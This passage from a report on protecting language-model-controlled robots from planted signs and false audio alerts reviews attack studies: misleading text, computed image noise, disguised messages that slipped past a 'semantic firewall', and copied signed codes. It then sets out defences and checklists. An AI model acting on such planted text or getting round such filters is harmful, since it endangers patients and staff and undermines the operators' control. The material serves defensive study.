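2. The second compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are helpful or misleading.
3. The third plans the action, following the helpful text or ignoring the misleading text.

The researchers tested this arrangement on seven models, using image-editing and simulated household tasks. Misleading text succeeded in an average of 2.46% of cases, and most models acted on more than 95% of the helpful text. On a real robot arm, the system warned the user about the wet paint on the toy and ignored the phrase in the artwork. GPT-4o got both cases wrong without the system.

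The improvement came mostly from the models following genuine signs more often. In the comparison of the individual steps, the undefended models followed between 0% and 11.5% of misleading text, so there was little to prevent. The average share of helpful text they followed rose from 19% to 88%, though DeepSeek-VL still followed only 38%.

The first two steps work well only together. With only the first added, Gemini's rate for misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36%, and Claude's from 11.5% to 29%. Giving a robot a better text reader without a way to judge the text may therefore increase its exposure. With only the second step, both models ignored nearly all helpful text.

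In the third step, if the second call has classed a sign as helpful, the planner no longer receives the user's request and acts only on the sign. An attacker who gets one sign classed as helpful therefore controls the whole task. It would be safer to keep the original task and let a helpful sign add a restriction, such as "don't touch the toy". The researchers expect official-looking signs to be a problem, because models tend to defer to authority as people do.

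Three calls also take longer than one. A slow robot could drive past a sign before it finishes judging it, or stop in a busy corridor while it decides.

None of this works well against patterns that make a model see wrongly. In the image-editing tests, the three-step system still let through 34% to 56% of attacks that used computed image noise. Compressing the image as a JPEG cut the success rate of the strongest of these attacks from 94% to under 4%. The noise was a set of faint changes to a digital image, so compression may do much less against a bold printed patch. There is more direct evidence for retraining the vision model, which worked for Yin and Zhang's robot arm.

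### Why warnings to the model and word filters fall short

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the robot's standing instructions telling it to distrust its surroundings. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this against false safety alerts delivered by sound, using seven versions of the instructions on four models. A simulated home robot received a picture, a task and a transcript of what its microphone had picked up.

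When the instructions treated sound as trustworthy, the five most effective alerts stopped the robot in an average of 67.6% of trials. Telling the model to treat all sound as unreliable reduced this to 11.7%, but the response rate to genuine hazards fell below 7% on every model. With an instruction to obey only registered voices, the alerts still stopped the robot in 57.8% of trials. That instruction could hardly have worked, because a written transcript doesn't prove who was speaking.

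Counting only stops also made some defences look better than they were. With the distrustful instructions, Qwen3-VL stopped in 10% of trials but did something other than its job in 98%, usually acknowledging the alert and waiting. It often failed to do its job even without an attack, so the alerts accounted for about 32 of those 98 percentage points. A hospital that tests a defence should therefore count completed deliveries as well as stops.

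Steinberg and Gal's study didn't use signs, but a planner may receive text read from a wall in much the same form as a transcript. They limit their conclusion to instructions given to the model and recommend testing defences outside the model, such as voice recognition before transcription and separate safety hardware.

One defence is a filter between the camera and the planner. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a "semantic firewall" for a simulated wheeled robot that reads labels and chooses between two zones. The firewall's first stage looks for known attack phrases and blocks any message that names both zones. If other text looks suspicious, a second language model decides whether it is malicious. The attacks succeeded in an average of 83.5% of trials across five models without the firewall, and none of the known patterns succeeded with it.

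Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised messages, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%) succeeded. All 58 successes came from two messages, one of which worked in all 30 of its trials and the other in 28. The 10.2% would therefore be misleading as a compliance rate, because a planted sign with one of those two messages would work nearly every time a passing robot could read it, while a sign with any of the other 17 would never work. The second stage couldn't stop the two messages because the first had classed both as clean and never passed them on.

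The firewall raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but with so few tests, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Each of those commands also named only one destination. A hospital notice that a clinic has moved from one floor to another names two destinations, as does almost any directory beside a lift, so a rule like the one that blocked many of the disguised messages might also block much of the hospital's genuine signage.

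### Checking the action

A sign does harm only through what the robot does next, so a check on the robot's actions can catch the effects of wording that filters miss.

The safety check has to be separate from the planner. In the printed-sign tests by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o's reasoning included the risk of a collision, but it still instructed the robot car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. A program that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and can overrule the planner would have prevented the collision, because the sign can't change the measurement.

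The software can detect that a robot is heading to the wrong ward, which an obstacle check would miss, by comparing the proposed destination with the job in the fleet system. It should use the original job record, because the planner's summary may already contain the sign's instruction.

Checking a sign's claim against the scene is useful when the robot can see the evidence. In one of the trust-boundary study's cases, a drone had to choose a rooftop, and a sign marked an occupied one as safe. The three-step system rejected the sign because people were visible on the roof. False alerts about things a camera can't see are harder to reject. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, a false report of a spill stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, and a false report of a fault inside the robot stopped it in 10.9%. Giving the planner readings from the robot's own temperature sensors might close that gap.

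The operator can also decide in advance how much any unverified sign may do:

| What the text calls for | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Slowing down or keeping away from something | Comply while it is in view |
| Stopping, or not using a route | Wait for up to a minute, then take another route or ask a person |
| Going elsewhere, handing over cargo or changing the job | Carry on with the job and report the sign |
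| Remembering something, or telling other robots | Wait for a member of staff to confirm it |

These limits reduce the harm even when the robot obeys. In the earlier example of ten-minute stops, a one-minute limit would cut the maximum time the hospital corridor is blocked from seven hours to 42 minutes, but it would not change the number of affected passes.

Asking a person is the most flexible check, but it can take much staff time. In the hospital corridor, robots can read the sign on 30 passes a day. If each pass produced a request, the staff would soon approve them without looking. The fleet software should send one request per sign, with a photograph, and apply the answer to every robot. It also needs a default for when nobody answers, as the queue of requests during San Francisco's power cut showed.

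### The argument over ignoring text

Making robots ignore all writing, or obey only writing whose source they can authenticate, would end much of the problem with written signs, but Burbano and colleagues object that both measures work only in highly constrained settings. Authentication needs a closed list of trusted people, such as the members of a household who talk to a smart speaker, and a public street or a disaster zone has no such list. They give the example of road workers who direct traffic with signs, whom self-driving cars already struggle to understand. Engineers give robots these models partly to help them cope with people and situations nobody planned for, and blocking text would remove some of that ability.

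A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose the hospital corridor has 20 genuine temporary notices a year that robots should heed, each up for one day. With 60 passes a day and a reading share of 50%, reading is useful on 600 passes a year. If someone plants a sign there once in ten years, it affects an average of 4.2 passes a year. Ignoring all text would therefore be worthwhile only if an affected pass did about 140 times as much harm as a missed notice. The difference in harm might be that large if the robot carries medicines and the typical notice is about a wet floor.

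The calculation assumes that the robot can learn about the wet floor only from the sign. If the porter who puts out the sign also marks the spot in the fleet software, the robot loses little by ignoring the sign. A hospital can train its porters to do this and a fenced warehouse can insist on it, but a city can't train everyone who might dig up a pavement.

How much a robot should respond to writing depends on where it works. Robots in a fenced warehouse can ignore all writing except the labels they need for their work. In a hospital, a reasonable compromise is to let unverified text make a robot more careful but never give it a new task or destination. An attacker could still stop robots there, so the time limit on stops matters. Sidewalk robots need to respond to strangers' signs, and for them Burbano and colleagues seem right that the robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its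 task and surroundings. They propose defences for this, including filters and further training of the models, but did not test them.

### A standard set of robot signs

If robots are to obey some signs, those signs could be made unambiguous. *LIBERO-VIFO* proposes a different shape and colour for each of eight categories of sign: prohibitions, required actions, hazards, permissions, targets and zones, handovers between people and robots, maintenance, and services such as charging. A pictogram inside the shape shows the action and the object. For example, a gripper and an object inside the prohibition frame mean the robot must not grasp that object.

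With a shared system of signs, robots would not have to interpret a sheet of paper written for nurses. It would also help an attacker, because a forger would need to learn only one design, and every robot built to the standard would be meant to obey it. In the earlier calculation for mixed fleets, a forged sign would then work on other models nearly as often as on the first, so buying different models would offer little protection. The proposal defines how signs look and what they mean, but includes no way to check who put one up.

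In the benchmark's tests of seven vision-language-action models, no model completed the task indicated by a visual cue when the spoken or written instruction named a different task. The models completed 84% to 95% of the instructed tasks in these tests, compared with 96% to 99% in ordinary tests without cues. When given no instruction, they completed 32% to 60% of the tasks that the cues indicated.

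A robot waiting for work may therefore be more exposed than one with a clear job. A simple precaution is to keep the action model switched off until the fleet system assigns a task. But the percentages may overstate the cues' influence. OpenVLA-OFT completed 60% of the tasks with no instruction, but none when told explicitly to follow the cue. It may have been guessing the task from the scene, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain some results.

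The same tests show why resisting signs isn't always good. A real robot arm kept stacking cups, as instructed, even though a note in front of it read "stop". This counted as resistance to an unauthorised cue. If a technician had put up the note because of a loose cable, ignoring it would have been a dangerous mistake.

### Signs that a robot can authenticate

A digital signature could let a robot tell a genuine sign from a forgery. The building's operator uses a secret key to compute a signature from the sign's content, and the sign carries the content and signature in a printed code. Every robot has the matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them. Changing a single letter of the content makes the check fail.

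The signature proves who wrote the content, but anyone can photograph a valid sign and print a copy. A copied "corridor closed" sign would pass the signature check in any corridor. The content should therefore include the sign's position and the direction it faces, so that the robot can compare them with its own estimated position.

This comparison also catches a genuine sign that somebody has moved, if the move is larger than the robot's positioning error. A hospital robot that knows its position to within 10 cm would detect that a sign had moved from one door to the next, but a sidewalk robot with an error of 5 m might not. A robot that has lost track of its position can't make the comparison at all.

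Someone could also photograph the closure sign during real building work and put up a copy in the same corridor a month later. An expiry date prevents this, but permanent signs would then need regular replacement. A building with 200 of them and a three-month limit would have to replace about 16 a week. Alternatively, the robots could download a list of withdrawn signs, but they would need to keep it up to date.

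Signatures also take up space. A common type is 64 bytes long, so a signed code with 40 bytes of content has to hold 104 bytes. A QR code with medium error correction needs a grid of 41 by 41 squares to hold that much, while a short identification number fits into 21 by 21. On a code 20 cm wide, the squares would be about 5 mm across for the signed content and 10 mm for the number alone, so a camera could read the simpler code from roughly twice as far away.

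The simpler code would work if the robot looked up the number in the fleet's database, which would hold the sign's meaning, position and expiry date. The database connection would then need the protection that the signature otherwise provides. In a building with reliable wireless coverage, a map could hold the same information and the robot would hardly need the sign. Signs with signatures are therefore most useful where the connection is poor, or where robots from several companies work in the same building without a shared map.

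Ordinary software should decode and check the machine-readable code before the planner receives anything. Vision-language-action models are too inconsistent to do this. In the LIBERO-VIFO tests, their task completion rate when told to follow such a code ranged from 0% to 71%.

Even perfect signatures leave two gaps. An attacker can cover or remove a genuine sign, and only a robot that expects a sign there will notice. If the robot also obeys ordinary writing, an attacker can write instructions on a sheet of paper, so signed signs reduce the compliance rate only if the robot refuses tasks from unsigned ones.

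### Getting the sign down sooner

Staff can recognise a false notice more easily if they have an inventory of the genuine ones, with a photograph of each busy spot and a record of who posted each notice, when, and when it should come down. An inspector can then compare the wall with the photograph without having to understand the text, which helps if a notice is in a language nobody on the shift reads. Burbano and colleagues misled a driving model with signs in Chinese and Spanish, and point out that English-speaking bystanders would be less likely to notice what such signs say.

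Places with more robot traffic should get proportionally more inspections. In the hospital example, robots make 200 passes a day at the only lift and 25 in each of eight wards. With one check a day at each of these nine places, robots pass a sign at the lift an average of 100 times before anyone finds it, compared with 12.5 times in a ward. About half of all passes are at the lift. If half of the nine daily checks take place there and the wards share the rest equally, robots pass a sign about 22 times on average wherever it is, so the lift is no longer the best target. This assumes evenly spaced checks that never miss a sign.

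If the fleet map lists the signs that belong in each place, a robot that reads an unlisted one can report it. In the hospital corridor, where robots make 60 passes a day and read the sign on half of them, the first report would come after two passes on average, or 48 minutes. If staff take two hours to respond, five more robots pass. The sign affects 35% of all passes, because some robots can't read it and others don't obey it. About 2.5 of the seven passes would therefore be affected, compared with 42 if the sign stayed up for two days. The alarm based on unexplained stops would have allowed about five affected passes, and it misses signs that misdirect robots without stopping them.

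The drawback is that every genuine notice nobody has entered in the map will also produce a report. If the hospital's staff put up ten such notices a week, they will get ten reports a week, which seems manageable. The estimate also assumes that legibility varies independently from pass to pass. That assumption fails if none of the robots' cameras can see a certain corner well, in which case no report will come from there.

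Each stretch of wall, especially in shared corridors, needs a named owner who will act on reports and has the authority to remove notices, including at night. The site should also have one contact point for all robot operators. When one company reports a suspicious sign, the contact can have it photographed and removed, ask the other companies to reroute their robots, and tell them when the sign was seen so that they can search their robots' maps and memories for false entries.

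### Standards and legal duties

Existing robot safety standards were developed to prevent accidents. Steinberg and Gal write that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, on robots that work alongside people, do not address attacks on how a language model interprets messages. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety, but these probably don't cover a paper sign, which needs no access to the robot's network or software. Because ISO 10218 is for industrial robots, a hospital or sidewalk delivery robot may fall under a different standard. A buyer should ask the supplier which standard the robot meets and whether the risk assessment covered misleading signs.

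The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closer. Annex III requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording isn't limited to network attacks, so a sign that made a robot drive into a patient could plausibly fall under it. Published experiments make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. A separate requirement on protection against corruption covers connected devices, software and data, but a planted sign can work without altering any of these.

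The regulation would still leave much of the exposure in place. A robot that waits needlessly or delivers laundry to the wrong ward may not create a hazardous situation. The design duties fall mainly on manufacturers and apply to machinery placed on the market from that date, so robots already at work may stay as they are for years. It is also uncertain how regulators and courts will treat planted signs. In the meantime, a buyer can put the requirement in the purchase contract, with an agreed test and a duty to repeat the test after each software update.

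### An order of work

A **site manager** can start with the steps that need no new technology:

1. Ask every robot operator whether its robots can act on text they see. Leave out the fleets that can't, unless they share a map with robots that can.
2. Find the few places with the most passes by the remaining robots, and ban notices from the walls they face there.
3. Name an owner for every wall along the routes, and one contact point for all operators.
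4. Photograph the legitimate signs and divide the inspections according to traffic.
5. Put up harmless notices to measure how long they stay, and change the inspections if the answer is too long.

For a **fleet operator**, limiting the damage comes before improving the model's judgement, because the limits work against signs that nobody has thought of:

1. List everything the planner can trigger, and block seen text from starting a new job, releasing cargo or changing a shared map.
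2. Check each action against the original job and the obstacle sensors, using software that the planner can't overrule.
3. Set a time limit for unexplained stops, and decide who answers the robots' questions and what happens if nobody does.
4. Save the image and the text behind each unusual decision, and report unfamiliar signs to the site's contact.
5. Separate reading from planning, then test the robot with both misleading and genuine signs.
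6. Repeat the test after every update, with enough trials. In Dorzhiev's study, one attack appeared to work every time in five trials but succeeded in only 61 of 100. Similarly, a robot that passes 100 trials without a failure could still fail about 3% of the time.
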